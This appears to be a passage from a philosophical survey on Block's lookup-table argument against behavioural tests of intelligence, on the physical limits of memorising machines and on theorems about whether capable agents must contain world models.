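Since we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do, a critic may accuse Block of merely redefining the word by adding a condition about internal processing. Block replies with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then copies the second's answer against the first, and continues this way throughout. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones must either win one game and lose the other or draw both. We might take him for a genius until we learned his method. We would then change our minds about Jones without changing what we mean by "intelligence", because the ordinary concept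 already allows that a performance can mislead us.

The story proves less than it seems to, because Jones, like the candidate who bought the answers, lacks the capacity he appears to have. His method would fail against a single opponent, while the lookup machine has no comparable weakness within the hour of conversation it is built for. Jones also succeeds by borrowing, and on Block's own account borrowing is not what makes the machine unintelligent.

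His second reply comes from Putnam's work on words for natural kinds, such as water. We usually recognise water as the colourless, tasteless liquid in lakes and rivers, but what makes it water is its chemical structure, H₂O. If a liquid that passed for water had some other structure, a chemist could say it was not water without redefining the word. Similarly, a system might meet all our usual criteria for intelligence and turn out to lack it.

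This argument works if the concept of intelligence is like the concept of water, but some concepts are different. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, give the example of an amplifier, which is anything that turns inputs into correspondingly bigger outputs, however it does so. If intelligence is also defined only by inputs and outputs, the lookup machine is intelligent. The comparison with water assumes that intelligence isn't defined this way, but doesn't show it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson still agree with Block that the machine has no intelligence.

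The water comparison also suggests that if "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans have, and humans turned out to be lookup machines, then lookup machines would be intelligent. Block isn't sure what he would say in that case. He points out that he could accept this conditional and still be right that the actual machine isn't intelligent, just as an atheist can accept that if he were God, God would exist. He also sees no reason to think that we are lookup machines. Readers can easily think of objections to his paper, and it is absurd to suppose that somebody recorded his sentences and their objections long ago and put both into their brains.

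### Could the behaviour be at fault?

A behaviourist can also agree that the machine is unintelligent, but for a different reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be "chaos inside".

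This position depends on finding a flaw in the system's behaviour. Foolish or irrelevant replies don't support it, because the programmers could have written better ones. A tape recorded last year has no answers about this week's news, which is a more promising objection. But people can be intelligent without following the news, and Block says the programmers could imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

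The machine's isolation from everything except text is a more serious shortcoming. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a similar limitation in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following an English instruction book. They deny that even the man and the book together understand the Chinese word for "book", because this system can respond only to words and not to books. The lookup machine can likewise tell the judge to take Rex to a vet, but it would do nothing if Rex walked into the room. We can notice this fault without opening the machine, which suits Ben-Yami's position. However, the robot version doesn't have this fault. It would pat the dog and help carry him to the car, while still looking up each movement in a list.

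Any such list is also finite. People stop talking eventually too, but with unlimited memory and enough motivation a person could perhaps go on sensibly for ever, whereas the machine would run out of entries. Block accepts that this difference is important but denies that a behaviourist can appeal to it, because describing the person's unlimited ability means separating the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, which already requires a theory of what goes on inside. His reply is reasonable, although he had earlier let the behaviourist mention some internal states, such as intact fuses, when defining a capacity. To rely on that concession, the behaviourist would need to describe the extra memory and motivation in the same physical way, without first identifying which parts of the system do the thinking.

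### Could the table be an optimised mind?

McDermott takes a more radical line and questions whether the machine is unintelligent at all. He begins with three ground rules for the discussion:

- The table must be exhaustive, with a separate entry for every possible conversation.
- Nobody may have made it by having thinking beings act out all the conversations.
- It must remain possible that some computer program could correctly model everything about a human mind except conscious experience.

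The first rule excludes labour-saving devices. In the conversation about the dog, a programmer could avoid writing many entries by storing the name and writing a single reply that fills it in. A program that does this is no longer a bare table. Some people believe that a collection of such tricks could pass the Turing test without intelligence, but McDermott treats that as a separate claim, for which its supporters have given no good argument.

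McDermott defends the second rule with a series of cases. If an actor sat in another room and typed Aunt Bertha's replies, that would be cheating. If instead a crowd of actors prepared a reply to every possible first remark, and a computer played back the one that fit, the judge would still be talking to actors, only with a delay. If the actors worked two or three remarks ahead, the delay would be longer, and eventually they would have recorded the whole tree before the judge arrived. In McDermott's view, the cheating doesn't stop at any step in this series.

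The last case in the series does differ from the earlier ones. In those, the judge's remarks determine which replies the actors prepare next, but once the actors have recorded the whole tree in advance, nothing the judge types can affect them. Block used this feature to distinguish his machine from a radio. Still, he can accept the second rule without much loss, since he thinks a table produced by accident would be no more intelligent.

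The third rule exists because the lookup machine would otherwise be unnecessary. If no program could ever model a mind, we would not need a special example to show that a program can pass the test without having a mind.

With the actors gone, McDermott needs another source for the table, and he proposes optimisation. Programmers routinely use software that rewrites a program into a faster one with the same behaviour. For example, an instruction to count to three and ring a bell at each number can become three instructions to ring the bell, with no counting. McDermott imagines a program that models Aunt Bertha correctly and is therefore, by the third rule, as intelligent as she is. The program has a store of beliefs. It reads a remark, uses the store to work out a reply, prints the reply, updates the store and waits for the next remark. An optimiser could turn it into a lookup table as follows:

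1. Make a separate branch of the program for every remark the judge could type first.
2. In each branch the remark and the program's beliefs are now fixed, so work out the reaction in advance. Replace the code that would have produced it with the finished reply and its timing, and settle any random choices at the same time.
3. Repeat this for the second remark in every branch, then the third, until the hour runs out everywhere.
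4. Throw away the store of beliefs, since the stored replies already reflect every effect it could have on the conversation.

The result is a huge list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed these remarks, print this". The original program stored the name Rex and looked it up later, whereas the new one has "Rex, dear" in some branches and "Max, dear" in others. The behaviour hasn't changed at any stage, so McDermott asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent. He finds no plausible point, and concludes that we can't dismiss out of hand the idea that the table is intelligent.

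McDermott also argues that people dismiss it so quickly because they picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, then transfer the clerk's ignorance to the whole system. He calls this misplaced anthropomorphism. He adds that any computer running for an hour can go through only finitely many states, so a tree diagram could also show everything it might do in that time, even if it reasoned its way from one state to the next. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to the tree diagram itself, but it doesn't defend the kind of machine Block had in mind, which moves from one state to the next by finding an entry in a list.

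Optimisation preserves the input-output mapping, but the earlier example of two children doing sums suggests that it can lose something else. Suppose Ben works through all 100 sums by counting on, and someone writes his answers on a card for Ann. Ann can now give the same answers by reading the card, but all the counting took place earlier, when Ben worked them out. Something similar happens in step 2 of McDermott's procedure. To find out how the Aunt Bertha program would react to a remark, the optimiser has to carry out the program's steps. If those steps amount to thinking, the thinking happens while the optimiser is building the table.

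This suggests that each round of optimisation moves some of the thinking out of the conversation and into the preparation. After one round, the program has a ready-made first reply and works out all the later ones. After two rounds, it has two ready-made replies. Eventually, the conversation contains no thinking. Just as no single lost hair makes a man bald, there need not be a single step at which intelligence disappears.

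It also means that McDermott's third rule creates a problem for his second. He disqualified tables that record the replies of thinking actors. But if the Aunt Bertha program can think, the optimiser is recording a thinking program's replies to every possible conversation. McDermott says the transformations are mindless, and the rules for rewriting the code may be, but following them involves running a program that, by hypothesis, has a mind.

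McDermott considers the objection that his procedure gradually replaces thinking with mere dispositions to print things. He replies that behaviourists failed because they could never finish analysing a belief into dispositions, whereas here the time limit makes the job finite. With a one-hour limit, one could spell out the belief that the dog's name is Rex as an enormous list of facts about what the program would print. This removes a practical obstacle to behaviourism, but Block denies that having those dispositions is the same as having the belief, and McDermott's reply gives us no reason to think that it is.

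In a passage McDermott quotes, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson complain that the machine's earlier state "plays the wrong kind of role" in causing its later ones. The dog's name shows what they might mean. In the original program, one stored name influences many replies. If an engineer changed it from Rex to Max halfway through the hour, the program would use the new name from then on. The table has no such item, so the engineer would have to change every relevant entry separately. McDermott thinks this is only a difference of detail, because in both programs one state leads to the next. A functionalist has reason to disagree, because the optimiser has removed the store in which the program's beliefs could combine to produce behaviour.

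Someone who thinks intelligence is only the capacity to give the right replies can still say that the table is intelligent, and that it makes no difference when the thinking took place. They can use McDermott's argument to resist the comparison with a toaster. The argument should not persuade anyone else, because the optimiser is guaranteed to preserve only behaviour, and the dispute is about whether behaviour is enough for intelligence.

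## Does it matter that a complete lookup table could never be built?

Nobody could build the lookup machine that Block and McDermott argue about, because its table would need far more entries than the universe has atoms. Some computer scientists think this rescues behavioural tests, since any system we could meet must produce its answers in some other way. Block thinks it makes no difference to his argument.

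### How big would the table be?

Block roughly estimates the number of possible hour-long conversations. He starts from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, by the usual estimate.

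The tree version is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. McDermott allows for longer remarks and gets a much larger number. Even when he limits the judge mostly to the 10,000 most common words, he counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. He estimates that the whole tree has about 10¹⁷˒⁵⁰⁰ entries, though 10³⁶⁷ remarks at each of fifty turns would give 10¹⁸˒³⁵⁰.

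Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks instead how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which makes it as hard to predict as a choice among 2⁵ = 32 equally likely words. That comes to about 16.67 bits a second, so after *t* seconds there are about 2^(16.67*t*) conversations to prepare for. If each one takes up at least one bit of storage, a store of *N* bits lasts for

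*t* = log₂ *N* / 16.67 seconds,

where log₂ *N* is the power to which 2 must be raised to give *N*.

For the largest store, Shieber fills a sphere the size of the universe with one bit per Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres across. This is a huge overestimate of what matter could hold. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so he gives the sphere a diameter of 13.8 billion light-years. Its radius is then about 2.18 × 10¹⁷ light-seconds.
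2. On his figures, a sphere with a radius of one light-second holds 4.76 × 10¹³¹ bits.
3. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the whole store holds 4.76 × 10¹³¹ × (2.18 × 10¹⁷)³, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁸³ bits.
4. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and 610 / 16.67 is about 36.6.

A table as big as the universe would therefore run out after about 37 seconds. The exact size of the store hardly matters, because doubling it adds only one bit of conversation, or 0.06 seconds. Shieber's conversion from metres to Planck lengths makes the store about 18 times too large, but correcting it shortens the time by only a quarter of a second. Leaving gaps in the table doesn't help much either, since a machine with replies for just one conversation in a million would last only 1.2 seconds longer.

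Most of this store would also be useless, because the replies have to reach the judge in time. In a 37-second conversation, the machine can't use anything stored more than 37 light-seconds away. A store of that radius holds only enough replies for 27.2 seconds of conversation, so its outer layers are out of reach too. When the calculation is repeated, the limit soon settles at 27.1 seconds. Shieber also considers a limit from the theory of quantum gravity, on which the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume. He also considers a store that engineers might almost imagine building.

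| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The universe, with one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, with time for signals to arrive | 27.1 seconds |
| The surface-area limit, with time for signals to arrive | about 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

By the same formula, an hour of conversation would need 2⁶⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ bits, or about 10¹⁸˒⁰⁰⁰. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber says that a memorising machine could pass a test only a few seconds long, "which is no Turing Test at all".

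### From the Chinese room to the Summation Room

The same point about size affects Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines answering Chinese messages by following an instruction book. People outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese, so he concludes that the right behaviour is not enough for understanding. A common objection, the Systems Reply, is that the system made up of Searle and the book understands Chinese even though Searle doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the book, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

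The computer scientist Hector Levesque objects that whether Searle would know Chinese after memorising the book depends on what is in it. If the book taught Chinese by way of English, he would. Nobody knows what a book for Searle's purpose would look like, so Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, replaces Chinese with arithmetic. In his Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must write down each list's sum.

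Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty levels. The person uses the first number in the list to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until they reach the answer, which they copy out. Levesque agrees with Searle that this is not adding, even if the person memorises the book. But Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10¹⁰⁰. On the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰, each atom would have to hold 10¹²⁰ sums. If a shorter edition contained 10²⁰ of the sums, which Levesque thought was about the most anyone could store, the chance of finding a randomly chosen list in it would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

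Book B is a pamphlet with four procedures:

1. Look up the sum of two digits in a table with ten rows and ten columns.
2. Use the table repeatedly to add a single digit to a three-digit number.
3. Use the second procedure repeatedly to add up a column of twenty digits.
4. Start with the rightmost column, write down the last digit of its total, carry the rest to the next column, and continue to the left.

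If the last digits of the twenty numbers add up to 93, for example, the person writes 3 and carries 9. Levesque says that anyone who follows Book B is adding, even if they have never heard of addition. The table in the first procedure is the same as Ann's card of single-digit sums, so looking up an answer can be one step in adding.

Levesque also describes a Book C, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person uses the device to work through the list. Levesque counts this as adding too, since it treats each ten-digit number as one enormous digit. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a person who read the answer off the device would not be adding. So the size of the stored table doesn't determine whether someone is adding. Levesque bases the distinction on how the books handle longer lists. Books B and C need only small changes,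 whereas each extra number would make Book A ten billion times longer.

Levesque concludes that no physically possible book could produce the sums without teaching addition. An open-ended conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than a sum, so he thinks nobody could fake that either. The argument rules out a book of ready-made answers, but it's less clear that it rules out every other way of speaking Chinese without understanding it. We call almost any general method of finding sums "addition", however odd it looks. Levesque himself makes this point about a fast method of multiplying, discovered in 1962, which is quite unlike the one taught in schools. "Adding" may therefore be like "amplifier", a word for anything that reliably gets a certain result, but Searle denies that "understanding" is a word of that kind.

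### What can a judge infer from a conversation?

A physically possible system that converses sensibly for an hour has to compress the table, generating its answers from something far smaller than a list of them. Book B does this by using regularities in arithmetic, such as the fact that every column works the same way. A conversational program would have to use regularities in language and in the things people talk about.

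Block suggests that a machine combining some stored conversations with simple tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored, misreads questions or rambles. He admits that such tricks only postpone the explosion in the number of entries. McDermott replies that they would not significantly reduce a number like 10¹⁷˒⁵⁰⁰. He argues that anyone who shrank the table enough would have had to solve the hard problems of representing knowledge and following a conversation, and that it would be odd to keep calling the solutions tricks.

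However, a judge sees only a sample of a system's answers, and a machine might have stored only those answers. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) addresses this problem with an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering questions chosen at random.

Suppose Peter claims that two complicated networks of dots and lines are different, rather than two drawings of the same network. Victoria can't check this herself, so she secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, redraws it with the dots rearranged, and asks Peter which one she started from. He can work out the answer every time if the networks differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, because her drawing could have come from either. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty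 right answers are therefore very strong evidence for Peter's claim, though not a logical proof.

Suppose a machine could respond sensibly in less than half of all possible conversations. Shieber calculates that its chance of responding sensibly in more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen conversations is below *e*^(−*k*/16). For 100 conversations that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does this well therefore almost certainly has a general capacity for sensible conversation. If each conversation lasts at least a minute, a table covering even half of the possible conversations would not fit in the universe. The judge can therefore conclude, without opening the machine, that it does not work by looking up whole conversations.

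The calculation assumes that the judge chooses at random from all possible conversations, which real judges don't do. They tend to ask ordinary questions, and a system could answer many of those from storage. A judge who wants Shieber's guarantee has to ask about unusual things. The judge also has to make sure the machine isn't passing on someone else's answers. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, much as Jones did with his two grandmasters.

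The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could reach by following fixed rules. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the lookup table to reply. He argues that people decide whether someone is conscious after exchanging far fewer than 10²⁰ bits. A finite table could in principle hold the right response to every exchange of that length, and a computer can search any finite table. So no theorem about what computers cannot compute shows that they must fail the Turing test. A sceptic can only argue that passing it would take too much time or memory.

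Aaronson thinks the important question is how quickly the resources a program needs grow as the conversation gets longer. If they grow as a polynomial, such as *n*², a conversation of length 100 needs 10,000 units of resources. If they grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ, it needs more than 10³⁰. In 2011 Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for a claim Penrose could have made, that every program able to pass the test needs exponential resources and so is not much more efficient than the lookup table. Language models have since made that claim very hard to believe. GPT-4.5, which usually fooled the judges in San Diego, runs on computers that fit in an ordinary data centre.

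*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) applies the same distinction to Searle's Chinese room. A person could not search an exponentially large table fast enough to pass for a Chinese speaker.

Aaronson also reports a bolder answer to Searle, that a compact program could pass only if it contained abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. He finds this "extremely interesting" but doesn't endorse it. It would mean that two systems with the same mapping could differ in whether they have a mind, because one needs exponential resources and the other doesn't. The numbers also show only that a compact program can't store all its answers, and a further argument is needed to show that abstract concepts are the only alternative.

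### Why a merely possible machine may be enough

Block replies that a claim about what intelligence is has to be right about every possible case, including those that physics rules out. If someone defined a square as a figure with four equal sides, a leaning diamond would refute the definition even if nobody could draw one.

This reply works against a definition of thinking but not a criterion for it. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, say that the table would matter only if Turing had meant to define thinking. Shieber takes a similar position, accepting that Block is right in principle and claiming only that the lookup machine gives us no reason to distrust the test in practice.

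A behaviourist might try to avoid the problem by treating the link between intelligence and sensible replies as a law of nature. Block answers that it would have to be a law of psychology, whereas the limits on storage come from physics. We can imagine a world where matter holds unlimited information but human psychology is the same as in ours. The lookup machine could exist in that world and would break the supposed law. Block also suggested that matter in our own universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit inside a head. Shieber correctly points out that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides, but Block's main argument doesn't depend on his suggestion about divisibility.

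### Adding efficiency to the definition

Another option is to write the size limit into the definition. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon described the task of intelligence as averting "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". If each step of a problem offers ten choices, three steps give 1,000 combinations and twenty steps give 10²⁰, so a clever system has to avoid trying them all. Dennett made the same point in 1978 in response to an early version of Block's paper. Under the amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that averts this explosion.

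Block has three objections to the amendment. First, it gives up the behaviourist's position, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its answers. Second, "averts" is ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might still qualify. If it means avoiding it altogether, humans might not qualify, since our own methods may work only because the problems we face are short. Third, the condition seems to have been added just to rule out one counterexample, and others may follow.

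Shieber has good answers to the last two. His calculations show that a bare table can't postpone the explosion for even a minute. He also says that a ban on exponential storage isn't arbitrary, because the machine's flaw is precisely that it has memorised its answers. But the first objection stands. Shieber shows that a judge can detect compactness from outside, which makes behaviour strong evidence about the process. Compactness is still a fact about the process, so anyone who requires it has accepted that the mapping from inputs to outputs is not enough.

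To show that more counterexamples would follow, Block describes a machine that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body. When light from a screen reaches your eyes, the machine calculates how the particles will move, and so which keys your fingers will press. It could control a robot that behaves just as you would. The amount of calculation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. The machine would be enormous, since a human body contains about 10²⁸ atoms, but 10²⁸ is tiny compared with 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Block says that when you do philosophy, the machine is only computing the paths of particles to mimic you. He also describes two similar machines that would be easier to build, one that simulates your neurons and one that simulates your psychology.

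These examples are much less convincing than the lookup table. The table has no stored beliefs that combine to produce a reply, whereas a good simulation of your neurons would have a part for each neuron, and these parts would affect one another in the same pattern as your neurons do. Many functionalists would say that such a machine thinks. Block calls the machines only "arguably" unintelligent, and Shieber reports that by 2002 Block agreed that this part of his paper "goes too far".

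Block also concedes that our intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He mentions the philosopher William Lycan's thought experiment in which you shrink to the size of a molecule and stand inside someone's brain. Watching the molecules bounce about, you might find it absurd that they had anything to do with an experience. If that reaction is no reason to deny that people have experiences, a similar reaction to a machine full of particle calculations is a poor reason to deny that it thinks.

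Whether or not they think, the three simulators would give the same answers, but one works with particles, one with neurons and one with mental states. All three are compact enough to escape the objection to the table, so compactness alone doesn't tell us which kind of process produces the answers. Similarly, someone outside the Summation Room who keeps receiving correct sums can be sure that the person inside isn't using Book A, but would have to study the person's speed or mistakes, or look inside, to find out whether they were using Book B or Book C.

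## Must a flexible agent contain a model of its world?

A system too small to store all its answers has to produce them from something smaller, and a world model is the obvious candidate. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an animal or person carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out actions in thought and choose the best before moving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against this view in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He held that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look at the room whenever it needs to doesn't have to store a description of it. His mobile robots found their way around using layers of simple reactions, such as turning away from anything too close.

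Craik and Brooks proposed ways that minds might work. Since 1970, several theorists have tried to prove that any agent that does well enough must have a model. Their theorems differ in how well the agent has to do and in what counts as a model.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, noted that people had often suggested the brain might build models of its surroundings, and wanted to show that it must. They studied regulation, which means keeping an outcome steady despite disturbances. A cow, for example, regulates its blood temperature. When icy air blows past, its skin senses the cold and its body makes more heat before its blood cools.

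In their theorem, a system's state and a regulator's response together determine an outcome. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a device can heat a room, do nothing or cool it. The room is comfortable only if the response suits the weather. The device responds correctly on mild and hot days, but on cold days it tosses a coin to choose between heating and doing nothing. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and cold with probability 1/6.

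Conant and Ashby measure success by entropy, which is zero for an outcome that is certain and one bit for a fair coin toss. The entropy here is about 0.65 bits. If the device always heats on cold days, the room is always comfortable and the entropy falls to zero. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* works through a more abstract case with the same numbers.

The proof generalises this example. If a regulator varies its response to the same state, and the responses lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. A regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy therefore never varies its response in this way. It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as needless complexity. So the simplest of the best regulators always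 gives the same response to the same state.

They call any regulator of this kind a model of the system, and they conclude that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models. But a regulator can meet their condition without containing anything we would normally call a model. If a room is so well insulated that it stays comfortable in any weather as long as nobody heats or cools it, a device that never does anything is a perfect regulator. It always gives the same response to the same state because it has only one response, and nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching it. Their measure of success is also odd. It is the entropy of the outcome, with lower entropy counting as better, so a thermostat that reliably kept a room at 350°F would get the best possible score of zero.

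### What a limited memory has to keep

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that Conant and Ashby give the regulator the system's state as a direct input, so it does not have to infer the state. A device that only copied its input would then count as a model. He proposes two fixes.

In the first, the regulator sees only some evidence about the state. If each possible state is as likely given one piece of evidence as given another, then the same response is best for both, and a regulator with no needless variation will give the same response to both. It therefore acts as if it had worked out the probability of each state and then decided, but it need not have done so. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which extends the result to regulators that minimise entropy, describes such theorems as behavioural rather than structural. They concern the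 relation between inputs and outputs, and any internal structure that produces that relation will satisfy them.

Wentworth's second repair does concern the inside. It has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator has to remember something from the first.
- It remembers as little as it can without making worse decisions.
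- The later information can present it with many different decisions. For any two different sets of probabilities that the first stage might suggest, there is at least one decision on which they call for different choices.

Suppose a gambler sees the sky in the morning but learns only in the afternoon which bet on rain she can take. If one kind of sky means a 30% chance of rain and another means a 40% chance, her memory has to distinguish them, because the bet might be worth taking only if the chance is above 35%. But if two different-looking skies both mean a 30% chance, no bet on rain would require her to tell them apart, and she should forget the difference. So what she remembers must correspond exactly to the probability of rain.

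This is a model in a much more ordinary sense. However, the proof depends on the third condition, which is not about behaviour. A gambler with spare memory could remember every detail of the sky, wait until the afternoon to work out the probability of rain, and still take exactly the same bets.

### Does a doorstop have beliefs?

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the requirement that a regulator be simple or the best possible. They count an agent as a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it and its surroundings stay in an acceptable range forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs change consistently as new information comes in, and they always imply that the agent is meeting its goal.

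The method is to list, for each internal state of the agent, all the conditions in the surroundings that can accompany it while regulation is working. For example, if a working thermostat is "on" only when the room is between 19°C and 22°C, an observer can treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range.

The theorem covers every good regulator because its definition of a model is so easy to satisfy. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one internal state and therefore one unchanging belief. They accept that this interpretation is trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, since the same system may allow several interpretations. Their work is close in spirit to Dennett's intentional stance. They do not conclude that an engineer has to start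 by building a model.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something more demanding. They show that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, then anyone who knows what it would do can work out how its surroundings really behave. Their framework has four parts:

- **The environment** has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, *P*. The agent always sees the current state, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
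- **A goal** is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state eventually and then a different one at the very next moment. A goal with *n* steps has depth *n*. Goals can also offer alternatives, so that achieving either is enough.
- **The agent** is a policy that gives an action for every goal and every history.
- **The failure rate**, *d*, says how far the agent may fall short. For every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *d* times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *d* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

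By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of *P* for every combination of state, action and next state. They prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) ).

The proof is a method for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot is in front of a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. A questioner who does not know this figure gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can step left and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or it can step right and then have the door open more than *k* times. The robot cannot change how often the door opens, so the most it can do is choose the likelier alternative.

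| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The questioner increases *k* by one each time and finds that 7 is the lowest value at which the robot's first step is to the left. She estimates *P* as 7/10. She uses only the robot's first step, so she never needs to see the door.

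We can still learn a good deal from an imperfect robot's choices. With a failure rate of 0.1, it has to choose correctly in all four rows, because the worse alternative is always far below 90% of the better one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could choose wrongly when *k* is 6 or 7, but not when *k* is 5 or 8. The switch would then come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

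The formula comes from the same reasoning with more pushes. In *N* pushes, the number of openings has an average of *NP* and a standard deviation of √(*NP*(1 − *P*)). A standard inequality shows that the switch lies within √(*NP*(1 − *P*)/(1 − *d*)) of that average, and dividing by *N* gives the error in the estimate of *P*. The goal has one step for the initial move and two for each push (making the push and getting the specified result), so *n* = 2*N* + 1. Replacing *N* with (*n* − 1)/2 gives the formula above.

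For *P* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/44.1), or about 0.10, when *n* is 50, and at most √(0.42/449.1), or about 0.03, when *n* is 500. Deeper goals can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (*d* = 0.9), goals of depth 442 would give the same precision as goals of depth 50 do when *d* is 0.1.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the door opened on one push in a thousand, the error at depth 50 could be as large as 0.007, seven times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without learning much about events that rarely happen.

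Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the method seems to work even for agents that are good only on average.

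But these agents had an explicit model by design, which they used to choose their actions. The method did not have access to that model, so the experiment shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model it already has, but not that an agent trained in some other way would acquire one. The errors stopped falling at depths of a few hundred, probably because the method was by then recovering the agents' own slightly mistaken models.

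### Which agents need no model?

Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need a model. Such an agent only has to know which action is best for each result it might want. Suppose that two switches turn on the same lamp with equal probability. Either switch is as good as the other, whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. The agent can choose perfectly every time, and we cannot infer the probability from its choices.

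The first theorem conflicts with Brooks's idea over the either-or goals. A robot can often avoid storing information by looking again, but looking doesn't help with these goals, because the robot has to commit itself with its first step, before it has pushed the door even once. An agent allowed to experiment first could start out knowing much less. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may sometimes have to commit themselves without experimenting, since a failed first attempt can be fatal.

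The theorem allows for training methods that never build an explicit model, but it implies that if such a method produces a competent enough agent, the agent's policy will contain the information anyway.

Some kinds of flexibility require more than the probabilities. According to Richens and colleagues, Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. For example, records of how a room's temperature and its thermometer reading change together could fit either direction of cause. An agent that pursues new goals in the same room can often rely on these records alone. But if somebody warms the thermometer with a hand, an agent that took the reading to be the cause would wrongly expect the room to get warmer.

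### Chance, hidden states and memory

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions.

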